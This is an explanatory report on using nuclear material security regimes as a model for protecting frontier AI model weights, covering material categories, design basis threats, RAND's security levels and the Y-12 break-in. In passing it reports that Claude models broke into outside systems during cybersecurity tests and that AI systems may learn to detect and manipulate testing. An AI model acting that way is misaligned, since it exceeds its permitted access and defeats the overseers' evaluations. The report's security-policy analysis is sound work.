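# Nuclear Material Security Regimes as a Model for Protecting AI Model Weights

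## What nuclear security protects and why AI weights are compared to it

Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts involving nuclear material or facilities. This is roughly the definition used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civilian nuclear technology. Since the 1970s, states have pursued nuclear security through treaties, technical guidance, assistance programmes and summits. Some writers on artificial intelligence now propose comparable arrangements for model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and modify the model. The proposals mostly concern frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time.

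### Why material is the bottleneck

A nuclear bomb needs weapons-usable material, which is either separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235). Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent of this isotope, and raising that share requires an enrichment plant. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and extracting it requires dissolving the intensely radioactive spent fuel in a specialised chemical plant. States have done both at great cost, but a terrorist group almost certainly could not, so it would have to steal or buy the material.

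The other obstacles are lower, though still high. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, Case Lackner and Kara (2025) judge that a modern weapon is probably beyond a non-state group. But enough information may already be public to build a crude device, which leaves access to material as the main bottleneck. On this point they cite *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction* by Wier and Bunn (2006), who warned against exaggerating the danger and thought a nuclear attack might be one of the hardest missions a terrorist group could attempt. Still, Wier and Bunn saw little reason for confidence that a highly capable group with enough material would fail. No such group has ever built a bomb, so this is an engineering judgement that can't be checked against real cases.

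A better-known example is weaker evidence. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper from public sources, and the US government classified the result. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, includes Phillips's account of his aim, which was to show that plutonium needed stronger protection. Nobody built the device, and a paper design leaves out most of what can go wrong during construction. Still, the episode suggests that keeping bomb designs secret was never going to be enough.

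The quantities involved are small. Case Lackner and Kara put the thresholds for the category of material that leads most directly to an improvised weapon at 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. Five kilograms of uranium metal take up about a quarter of a litre.

So states put their fences, alarms and guards around the places that hold material. They cannot unpublish physics or stop people from learning to machine metal, and they do not have to, as long as the kilograms stay where they are. This is the reasoning that people want to borrow for AI: find the one ingredient that a malicious group cannot make for itself, and guard it harder than anything else. (Nuclear security also covers sabotage of reactors, where the danger is a release of radiation and nothing needs to leave the site. Theft is the part that bears on weights.)

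### Thieves, states and arsenals

In nuclear security, each state guards the nuclear material on its own territory against thieves and saboteurs. The IAEA advises states and helps them on request.

Nuclear safeguards are international checks that a state is not diverting its own civilian material to weapons. IAEA inspectors verify what the state has declared. Armed guards don't prevent this kind of diversion if they work for the government that wants the bomb. In arms control agreements, governments limit the weapons they hold or might build, often with some means of checking on one another.

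Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" usually mix up safeguards, security and safety. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, called for urgent regulation of AI in New Delhi in February 2026 and suggested a coordinating body similar to the IAEA, according to QOSHE's *OpenAI's Altman* (2026). Miles Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* (2025), described a body whose inspectors might know where the biggest data centres are, check that no chips had gone missing and that nobody was smuggling weights out on thumb drives, and audit the AI systems themselves. Tracking chips resembles safeguards. Checking for smuggled weights is security, and the IAEA has no general right to inspect a state's guards and locks. Auditing the systems is closer to safety regulation.

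Arms control for AI has its own literature. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) draws on the history of nuclear weapons verification to advise people who want to verify limits on AI, and urges them to do the technical work before the politics look promising. The draft treaty in *Summary* (2026), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would forbid its signatories to develop artificial superintelligence. It would also recognise a right to carry out narrow military operations against facilities where development went ahead, if other methods failed. A treaty like this restrains developers, so even perfect protection against thieves would not satisfy it.

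AI arms control does depend on weight security, however. Monitoring how a state uses its AI models is hard because an inspector would have to see every running copy. One promising approach, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), is to confine the weights to a few data centres. That works only if nobody, including insiders, can take a copy out, and if the other party can verify this. According to the same paper, protection against the most capable states could take many years to build.

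### The regime in outline

States put the nuclear security regime together piece by piece.

| Date | Step | What it added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1972 | First IAEA recommendations on physical protection | Non-binding advice on barriers, alarms, guards and procedures; reissued from 1975 as INFCIRC/225, now in its fifth revision (2011) |
| 1980 | The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material ("the Convention") opens for signature | Binding duties, chiefly for civilian material in international transport |
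| 1991 | Cooperative Threat Reduction, or the Nunn-Lugar programme | US money and equipment to secure weapons and material as the Soviet Union broke up |
| 2005 | The Amendment to the Convention, in force since 2016 | Binding duties for material inside a country and for nuclear facilities |
| 2010–2016 | Four nuclear security summits | Pledges by national leaders |

*AI Nuclear Security and the International Legal Framework* (2025), a study from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, also covers UN instruments such as the convention against terrorist bombings. Binding international rules for protecting nuclear material within countries' own borders entered into force 44 years after the first recommendations. Proposals to use the regime as a model for AI, which changes within months, need to account for that delay.

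### What a thief of weights gets

Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computation, a great deal of data, and technical improvements that a company's researchers have worked out over years. The weights are the result. The US research organisation RAND (2024) says it focuses on weights because anyone who steals them avoids having to assemble all these inputs again. The computation alone for OpenAI's GPT-4 would have taken a single graphics processor thousands of years, and training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those models are now old, but the figures give an idea of how much a thief would save.

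A thief still needs two things, the first of which is computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word, and three words make about four tokens). At that price, GPT-4's training bill would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. This comparison somewhat understates the thief's difficulty, because a model whose weights fill terabytes will not run on a laptop, and the thief would have to find or rent specialised machines. A small gang could perhaps run a few copies, while a state with its own data centres could run many.

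The thief also needs the architecture, the structure the model had before training began. RAND does not consider this much of an obstacle, because an architecture is a small amount of information that many employees have to know and an engineer can memorize, and an attacker might be able to infer it from the weights anyway. Like bomb design in the nuclear case, it is useful to a thief and probably impossible to contain. RAND therefore recommends focusing on protecting the weights, which are large and which few people need to read in full.

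The theft is dangerous, as well as expensive for the victim, because the developer loses control of the model. A company that serves its model over the internet can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that an adversary who has the weights could remove the model's protections and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that closed models are attractive to everyone from amateur hackers to governments because they are on average more capable than open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download.

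So far this is mostly a forecast. As of December 2025, the same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. But RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press coverage of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

### Who draws the comparison, and for what purpose

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are now very common in policy debate, as Gibbons (2026) complains in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. Comparisons between model weights and nuclear *material* are rarer and more specific.

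The most direct comparison comes from Irma Argüello, who has a background in nuclear security and chairs the NPSGLOBAL Foundation, a security non-profit in Buenos Aires. *Safety is not Enough* (Argüello, 2025) starts from a distinction familiar in the nuclear field between safety, which deals with accidental failures, and security, which deals with deliberate misuse. Argüello thinks the AI debate has attended to safety and neglected security. She argues that bomb blueprints have existed for decades, so the bottleneck is access to the plutonium or uranium for the core. For AI, she writes, "model weights are the fissile core", because they concentrate all the data and computation that went into training.

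Argüello is concerned mainly with publication, though, and only secondarily with theft. A developer who releases weights gives the capability to unknown people and cannot take it back, so she wants enforceable international rules in place before anyone releases the most powerful models. The comparison with plutonium supports that argument reasonably well, since nobody would send plutonium to anyone who asked for it. It is a weaker argument for copying the nuclear regime, and Argüello does not really use it that way. She calls the analogy a warning and not a template, and she objects to importing nuclear safeguards because they favoured some powers over others. She also writes that states have never achieved a binding convention on nuclear security. This is wrong as written, since she counts 138 parties to the amended Convention in her own footnote. She may mean the broader global convention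 that experts, including her, have long debated.

Others use the comparison to design governance schemes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an international project that would train a model and send the weights to licensed bodies in the participating countries, much as a central enrichment plant would ship low-enriched uranium to power stations. Monitors would then have to ensure that the recipients did not copy the model or fine-tune it (train it further) into something dangerous. Because the concern is a dishonest licence holder, the scheme is closer to nuclear safeguards than to nuclear security.

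*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes US federal oversight that would treat AI the way the country already treats nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons systems. Government agencies would define hazard levels and the protections required at each, and federal examiners based inside the companies would test whether those protections prevent the theft and misuse of models.

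For the academic literature there is a survey by Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 scholarly works that draw explicitly on nuclear history or institutions for lessons about governing AI, and sorts them into four problem areas:

- The early development and governance of transformative technologies. These works go back to the years around the first bomb, to physicists' attempts at secrecy and to the failed Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy.
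- International security risks and strategy. Here the subjects are technology races and deterrence, including a proposal that rival powers hold each other back by threatening each other's AI infrastructure.
- International institutions and agreements. The IAEA is the favourite model, and most of the analyses also stress its limits.
- Domestic safety regulation. Researchers look to nuclear and aviation regulators for ways to manage risk, assign liability and report incidents. Hatz finds this group the most optimistic.

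Hatz thinks critics misjudge what people use the analogy for. They often dismiss it because the two technologies differ so much. Nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence and stability, as well as examples of failed approaches to avoid. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once made equally ambitious ones. None of these uses requires the two domains to be closely alike, and it is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

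This is a fair defence of the works she reviews. It is less helpful for borrowing actual security rules, because a rule has to work in its new setting. Protection against theft is also not one of the four areas, and the review mentions securing weights only in passing, as one item in a larger national strategy. The most relevant episode may be the Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, which Hatz takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord concludes from it that even security on the level of Los Alamos would let the key ideas out. The spies took information, as a thief of weights would, though a few key ideas are far easier to carry away than terabytes of numbers.

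### Three objections

Argüello herself concedes the facts behind the main objections to treating weights like plutonium. The most obvious is that weights are easy to copy. Unlike a plutonium thief, someone who steals weights leaves the owner's original in place and can hand out any number of copies. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* calls the copying trivial for anyone with unthrottled access, even when the files run to terabytes. RAND sees some advantage in large files because they make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent.

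Ownership also differs. Governments made the first weapons-usable material and still hold most of it, while companies hold most of the weights worth stealing. A treaty binds states, so each government would have to pass its duties on to private companies. Plutonium can sit in a locked vault for years, but companies have to keep a commercial model available to customers at all hours, and RAND notes that this limits how far they can isolate it.

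Finally, weights contain no rare material. A group cannot build a nuclear bomb without fissile material, but a rival with chips, data and good engineers can train a comparable model without stealing anything. Several of the works in Hatz's review therefore treat advanced chips, which are physical and come from few suppliers, as the nearer equivalent of enriched uranium. That comparison is also imperfect. Citing a study of computing power by Sastry and colleagues, Hatz reports that once someone releases the trained weights, controlling the hardware may no longer keep the capability from spreading, a problem with no direct parallel in nuclear material.

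## Deciding how much protection each asset needs

States match the protection of nuclear material to the consequences of its theft or sabotage, which is called a graded approach. Guarding all of it as heavily as a warhead would be very expensive, and most of it does not need that. For example, a university may hold a few grams of plutonium in a sealed instrument, and a fuel factory may hold tonnes of uranium that nobody could use in a bomb without an enrichment plant. INFCIRC/225, the IAEA's non-binding recommendations, sets out the procedure. The state assigns the material to one of three categories and describes the attackers it expects. The operator then has to build protection that would defeat those attackers.

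### Sorting the material

A stock's category depends on which element it contains, how enriched it is, how much of it there is and how radioactive it is. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reprints the IAEA's table in *Appendix M to Part 110* of its regulations. These are the thresholds for unirradiated material, which here includes anything that gives off little radiation:

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
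| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-233 (an isotope that reactors make from thorium) | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235, enriched to 20 percent or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched to between 10 and 20 percent | – | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
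| Uranium-235, enriched to less than 10 percent | – | – | 10 kg or more |

The last three rows count only the uranium-235. At 20 percent enrichment, 5 kilograms of uranium-235 is contained in 25 kilograms of uranium. Amounts too small for Category III, along with natural and depleted uranium, need only "prudent management practice", in the wording of the NRC text.

Radiation can lower the category, because it makes material harder to steal. A state may treat Category I fuel as Category II, or Category II fuel as Category III, while the dose rate one metre from the unshielded fuel exceeds 1 gray per hour. Ordinary spent fuel from power reactors starts in Category II. A dose rate of 1 gray per hour might not deter a thief who expects to die anyway, since a person standing a metre away would probably take four or five hours to receive a fatal dose. Spent fuel also becomes less radioactive with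 age, so after some decades it no longer qualifies for the lower category.

A laboratory with 2.4 kilograms of freshly separated plutonium has a Category I stock, because it holds more than 2 kilograms. Another laboratory has 30 kilograms of uranium enriched to 19.75 percent, a common figure for research reactor fuel. This stock contains 5.9 kilograms of uranium-235, which at that enrichment puts it in Category III, so it gets less protection than the plutonium even though it is heavier. If the uranium were enriched to 20 percent, it would contain 6 kilograms of uranium-235 and belong in Category I.

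The 20 percent enrichment line for uranium is a convention, since nothing physical changes at exactly that point, and people can reasonably argue about where it should be. But once states have agreed on it, two technicians with a balance and a mass spectrometer will put the same drum in the same category, whatever they think of the convention.

The category then determines where the material may be kept. INFCIRC/225 recommends an area with controlled access for Category III, a protected perimeter with intrusion detection for Category II, and a hardened area inside that perimeter for Category I.

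### Describing the attacker

An operator needs to know who might attack a Category I stock before deciding how thick the walls around it should be. A design basis threat is a state's official description of the attackers that a facility's protection must be able to defeat.

To write one, intelligence services and police collect what they know about groups that might want nuclear material: how many people they have used in past attacks, what weapons they can get, whether they recruit insiders. Officials strike out the groups and abilities they find implausible. Then comes a political decision, because the government has to settle how much of the remaining threat an operator can reasonably be expected to handle and how much to leave to the police and army. (Whether a private operator must be ready for a foreign state is a legal question of its own.)

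The US government publishes an outline of its design basis threat but keeps the exact numbers secret. The attackers in the outline are well trained, use force or stealth, and can operate in more than one team. They have automatic weapons, explosives, and possibly help from an insider. INFCIRC/225 recommends a design basis threat for Category I material and for plants where sabotage could release a great deal of radiation. For everything else, a state can use a simpler threat assessment.

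The advantage of this method is that it can show when an operator's protection is inadequate. Engineers can take each route to the vault and work out whether the described team would get away with the material before the guards could stop them. But the description of the team is only a forecast, and the US regulator had to rewrite its version after 11 September 2001, when nineteen men attacked in four coordinated teams.

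### RAND's attackers and security levels

The nearest equivalent for model weights is RAND's 2024 report, which draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND sorted attackers by resources and skills into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each class can do everything the classes below it can. RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker each should be able to stop.

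| Level | What it must withstand | Who that includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones attacking at random |
| SL2 | Most professional but opportunistic attacks (OC2) | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
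| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups; the top countries can mount over 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | The strongest states, with teams and research tailored to a single target |

To match defences to attackers, RAND listed 38 attack vectors in nine groups, ranging from exploiting outdated software, through bribery and getting a spy hired, to an armed break-in and a military takeover. Experts scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, as a rough estimate of how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. RAND then assigned the defences against each vector to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight vectors were probably out of reach for OC1 to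 OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so the measures against them are needed only at SL4 or SL5. RAND adjusted the result in several rounds with the experts, so the levels don't follow mechanically from the scores.

A security team can use RAND's framework much as a nuclear engineer uses a design basis threat. The team chooses an attacker, then checks each attack route to see whether it is open. But a nuclear operator must defend against the threat the state specifies, whereas RAND cannot require a company to defend against a particular attacker. RAND also says its security levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

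The estimates are also weakest for the two most capable classes of attacker, OC4 and OC5, where they matter most. RAND's experts largely agreed about what the three lower classes could do but disagreed much more about these two. RAND thought the scores were more likely to be too low than too high, because most operations by well-resourced states never become public. A government writing a design basis threat can at least consult its own secret intelligence about them.

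RAND put criminal gangs and insiders in the same class, SL3, because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap. A company with good defences against outsiders but poor ones against its own staff has therefore not reached SL3, and readers cannot tell why from its rating alone.

Attackers also improve. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic concludes that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools that once separated well-resourced state operations from individuals. It had a close view of the cases, but only of those it caught. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, had broken into OpenAI. Breaking into a company falls far short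 of copying its weights, but a break-in by a small firm is what one would expect if the classes of attacker were becoming harder to tell apart.

The levels are still meaningful because RAND defines SL3 by the attackers it stops, but the list of measures goes out of date. A company that implemented every SL3 measure from 2024 might not be able to keep out criminals in late 2026.

### Which models need which level

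RAND explains what it takes to stop a given attacker, but not which models need that level of protection. In the nuclear procedure, the category table determines the level each asset needs before anyone designs physical defenses, and AI has no agreed equivalent. RAND calls the assessment of a model's risk to society a nascent field, and suggests that developers might eventually scale protection to the assessed risk, or protect potentially risky models by default until someone has assessed them.

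The nuclear table is hard to apply to model weights partly because it relies on quantity. A laboratory can get out of Category I by keeping less plutonium, but a developer cannot reduce the harm a theft would do by keeping fewer copies of a model, because one complete copy gives a thief everything. Deleting spare copies is still worthwhile because it leaves fewer places to guard.

The bigger difficulty is measuring a model's dangerous abilities. A spectrometer can measure uranium enrichment, but no instrument can measure these abilities from the weights. Testers have to give the model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software or planning a laboratory procedure, and infer its abilities from the results. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure shows only that these tasks, with these instructions and tools, did not bring it out.

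Plutonium-239 changes slowly, with a half-life of about 24,000 years, but developers know that a model can become more useful to a criminal within months as people find better ways to use it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to its change log, Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests in 2024 because they might miss emerging risks or be too conservative. It now asks its staff to make a positive case that a model is far enough from a dangerous threshold. The 2024 version also called for a full reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) or after six months of accumulated improvements made after initial training.

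Recent cases show how much judgement goes into this:

- In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its upcoming model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI had not shown that Astra had these capabilities. It acted because it could not show the opposite, which seems the right way round.
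- Anthropic's report of February 2026 put the risk from its models automating research at "very low". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument with access to some non-public material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and noted significant problems with its analytical rigour. The conclusion may still have been correct, but two expert groups looked at much the same evidence and could not agree on what it established.
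- By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of that ability had saturated, says the blog summary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). When models score near the maximum, a test can no longer tell a strong model from a much stronger one. Anthropic's August report rated the risk "low", with less conviction than before.

Tests can miss a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. After Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment that severe. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* also mentions that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, a problem that doesn't arise when inspectors measure uranium.

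A company's published risk rating usually combines what a model can do with how well the company controls it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic discovered that its filters against biological misuse had been off for contractors for eleven months, and then marked down a safety verdict it had published in February, although the models had not changed. The nuclear table avoids this confusion, because a broken alarm makes a site less secure but leaves its plutonium in Category I. Deciding how much protection a model needs likewise requires rating it without its safeguards, especially since a thief can remove many of them.

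### One model under three sorting rules

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The training data includes a lot of biology, and some of the text comes from a larger, more capable model, a technique called distillation. In a test before release, the model can't help experts develop a new pathogen. Eight months later, someone connects it to a search engine and specialised design software, and it can then help experts do this.

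The simplest way to sort this model is by training compute. Laws already do this for other purposes. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶. The hypothetical model falls below both thresholds, so a table based on either would give it light protection, but the operation count leaves out most of what the larger model contributed. Sorting by compute can also overprotect a model. A huge model trained only to generate video would fall in the top category even though it contained very little information about pathogens.

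The big advantage of compute is that the company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and an auditor can check the figure afterwards against records of chips and hours. This is the closest AI equivalent to weighing plutonium. Knowing the figure in advance also lets the company have its security in place on the first day of training, when there is already something to steal.

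Sorting by tested capability bases protection on the danger itself. But a model can be tested only after its weights exist, and in this case the result is wrong for eight months. If a thief copies the weights in the second month, moving the model up a category in the ninth is too late. Nuclear operators also reclassify material, for instance when spent fuel loses its radioactivity, but they can predict that change decades ahead. The company could allow for surprises by setting a low test score as the trigger for heavy protection. It would then sometimes pay to protect a model that answers exam questions well but is no help in a real laboratory.

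The developer could also apply its own thresholds. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, has one threshold for models that significantly help "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" make new chemical or biological weapons with potential for harm far beyond that of COVID-19. Another covers models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. With thresholds like these, the developer can consider context that a compute figure leaves out, such as the eventual link to design software. But the people making the decision work for a company that wants to release the model, and the hypothetical company might well conclude in good faith that its model doesn't meet either threshold.

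Even a model in the right category may not get the protection that goes with it. For both the threshold on new chemical and biological weapons and the one on automated research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but it promises less on its own. For the weapons threshold, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing package, ASL-3, to a wider set of uses. For automated research, it plans ambitious research projects on security. Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused to build stronger defences while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace. Anthropic may be right, but the result is a gap between category and protection that a nuclear licensing system is designed to prevent.

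Anthropic has also stopped specifying lists of controls for future capability levels, which it found too rigid. It now asks which attackers a developer should be able to stop and whether the developer can argue convincingly that it would stop them. This is a sensible response to fast-changing technology, and it resembles a design basis threat more than a category table. But someone has to judge the argument, and Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to do this for all the relevant developers.

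Given these errors, a company could use the measures in a particular order. Before training, it could set a provisional category based on the planned compute and any stronger models whose outputs it intends to use, choosing the higher one when in doubt. It could then lower the category if test results supported doing so by a wide margin. RAND's idea of protecting unassessed models by default fits this order. The drawback is that the company would spend a lot on security for models that turn out to be harmless.

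*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a variant that relies less on sorting. Protection would rise with risk, as in the companies' policies, but from a minimum strong enough to defeat OC4 attackers. It would also cover models that a company uses only internally, just as the nuclear system puts plutonium in Category I whether or not its owner plans to sell it. A high minimum reduces the damage from a sorting mistake, but someone must still decide which models count as frontier models, and the hypothetical model above could be missed at that step.

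### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level at which a company can keep out most criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government. The rating came from two unnamed people, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic disputed its description of the reviews, saying RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems.

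If so, the rating is an outside estimate, and no regulator would license a plutonium store on that basis. RAND itself says that judging which real systems meet its levels is challenging and even controversial. Other evidence comes from Brianna Rosen, a former member of the White House's National Security Council staff who has looked closely at both companies' security. She told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, quotes her and lists the improvements she wants: isolating systems from outside networks, tighter control of suppliers, and less access for employees. Mehta points out that such measures could also slow model development.

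Anthropic's own statements carry more weight, since a company has little reason to understate its security. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the ASL-3 protections are meant to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. This fits a rating slightly below SL3 fairly well, because SL3 is supposed to deal with insiders too. Anthropic lists ten controls that protect its weights, but the public version of the report blacks out the caveats on six of them and does not identify which six. There may be good reasons for that, but outsiders still cannot work out the security level for themselves.

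The evidence about OpenAI is weaker. It consists of the two unnamed sources, Rosen's judgement, and a remark in the report by Anthropic, a competitor, that no frontier developer can stop the attackers Anthropic left out of scope.

In an earlier estimate, given in the May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart thought that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few might have started on parts of SL4 (Thiergart, 2025). Thiergart, who co-leads a task force that wants to make SL5 possible for US developers within three years, called this a personal estimate because no company publishes its level. Some weights were still on researchers' own machines and laptops at the time, which even SL2 rules out. If both estimates are about right, the two companies have moved up by less than one level in a year and a half.

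Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and should be required to. Mehta reports that Rosen wants the government to give them classified threat assessments and specialist help. A nuclear operator already gets much of this through the design basis threat, which describes the threats that the state's intelligence services think the operator faces.

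## Stopping theft from a site, including by insiders

Once a nuclear operator knows which attackers to expect, it has to stop them before they leave with the material. Engineers divide this job into detection, delay and response. Sensors and staff notice an intruder, fences and walls slow the intruder down, and guards or police arrive to end the theft. They have to arrive before the intruder, once detected, can get past the remaining barriers. Engineers lay out nuclear sites to meet this timing rule, which also applies, up to a point, to files on a network.

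### Eighteen minutes to rob a vault

Suppose thieves want plutonium from a vault. They need 1 minute to cut the outer fence, 1 to cross the open ground behind it, 3 to force the building's door, 8 to break into the vault, 2 to collect the containers and 3 to get out. That makes 18 minutes. After an alarm, the guards need 10 minutes to check the cameras and arrive in force.

| Where the thieves set off the first alarm | Delay remaining | When the guards arrive |
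| --- | --- | --- |
| Getting through the fence | 17 minutes | 7 minutes before the thieves are out |
| Getting through the building's door | 13 minutes | 3 minutes before the thieves are out |
| Getting into the vault | 5 minutes | 5 minutes too late |

The barriers are identical in all three rows, and only the sensor that detects the thieves changes. Delay before the first alarm doesn't help, because no guard is on the way yet, so a wall that took half an hour to dig through would be useless outside the first sensor. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025), a US training course, therefore includes "delay after detection" among its design principles. It also includes "balanced delay", because a massive vault door is of little use if thieves can come through the roof in two minutes.

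Operators can make up for weaker barriers with faster guards, or the reverse. In its implementing guide for INFCIRC/225, the IAEA gives the example of a site where barriers delay attackers only briefly but guards arrive quickly. Guards can try to keep attackers from reaching the target, stop them before they finish, or stop them from carrying material past a certain boundary. Stopping attackers at the boundary doesn't prevent sabotage, but it can prevent theft because a thief still has to get out, which is why the last 3 minutes count in the example.

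Those minutes are averages, and in reality sensors fail and guards get held up. Sandia National Laboratories' *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* describes a computer program that allows for this. It calculates the probability of interruption, which is the chance that the guards arrive before the thieves have finished:

P(interruption) = P(alarm) × P(guards in time, given an alarm)

*EASI Model*, a textbook version of the method, calculates the chance of an alarm by multiplying the chance that a sensor detects the intruder by the chance that the message reaches the guards. Sandia National Laboratories (2005) adds that somebody has to assess the alarm, since an alarm that the officer ignores does not count as a detection.

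Give each of these steps a 95 percent chance of working, and all three work about 86 percent of the time. Then let the thieves' remaining time and the guards' arrival time both vary around their averages in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. After an alarm at the fence, the guards arrive in time in about 95 percent of cases. After an alarm at the door, they do so in only 76 percent. For a site with both sensors, the calculation adds the cases where the fence alarm works to those where it fails and the door alarm works:

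0.86 × 0.95 + 0.14 × 0.86 × 0.76 ≈ 0.91

So the guards arrive in time about nine times in ten. Engineers separately calculate the chance that the guards then defeat the attackers. The nine-in-ten figure comes from multiplying probabilities, which is valid only if the two alarms fail independently. On a real site, they often share cameras, guards and a maintenance budget.

### The break-in at Y-12

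The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores highly enriched uranium for US nuclear weapons. In 2012 it planned to spend about $150 million on security, and it had a reputation as one of the most secure sites in the country. Early on 28 July that year, three peace protesters, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached the wall of the uranium store.

The alarms went off as designed. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes what happened next:

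- A fixed camera that covered the area had been out of service for about six months.
- One officer checked the alarm with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow. The picture showed the protesters cutting a fence, and the officer missed them.
- Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside.
- Officers heard the protesters hammering on the building and took them for maintenance workers.
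- The first officer to drive up answered a phone call in the car, and noticed the protesters only when they came over to surrender.

*Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by POGO, a group that monitors the US government, puts the wait for that officer at 20 minutes. Guards who took that long to respond would have lost the plutonium in every row of the table above.

The protesters didn't enter the storage building or try to steal anything, so the break-in tested only the outer layers of security, and the building itself might have kept intruders out. But the break-in was close to a worst case for detection. At hearings covered by Oak Ridge Today, members of Congress heard that years of false alarms set off by animals may have "numbed" the guards. Oak Ridge Today also reported that a federal letter to the site's contractor described the plans for responding to several alarms at once as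 inadequate.

Money was also a factor. Builders had dropped a planned delay barrier around the store, though officials disagreed about whether cost was the reason, and the guard company had recently cut patrols. Federal and contractor officials received a daily list of broken equipment, but according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General they never assessed the combined effect of the outages, which meant they were treating the failures as independent. An assessment two months before the break-in had found a high probability of detecting intruders, but it covered only the alarm system.

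AI companies could fail in the same way. Their security staff also deal with large numbers of alerts, most of them harmless, and more sensors will not help if staff have stopped believing the alerts.

### How long two terabytes take to leave

A company can delay the theft of model weights over a network by capping how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. At 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, copying a 2-terabyte model (16 trillion bits) takes about 27 minutes. At 10 megabits per second, it takes about 18.5 days.

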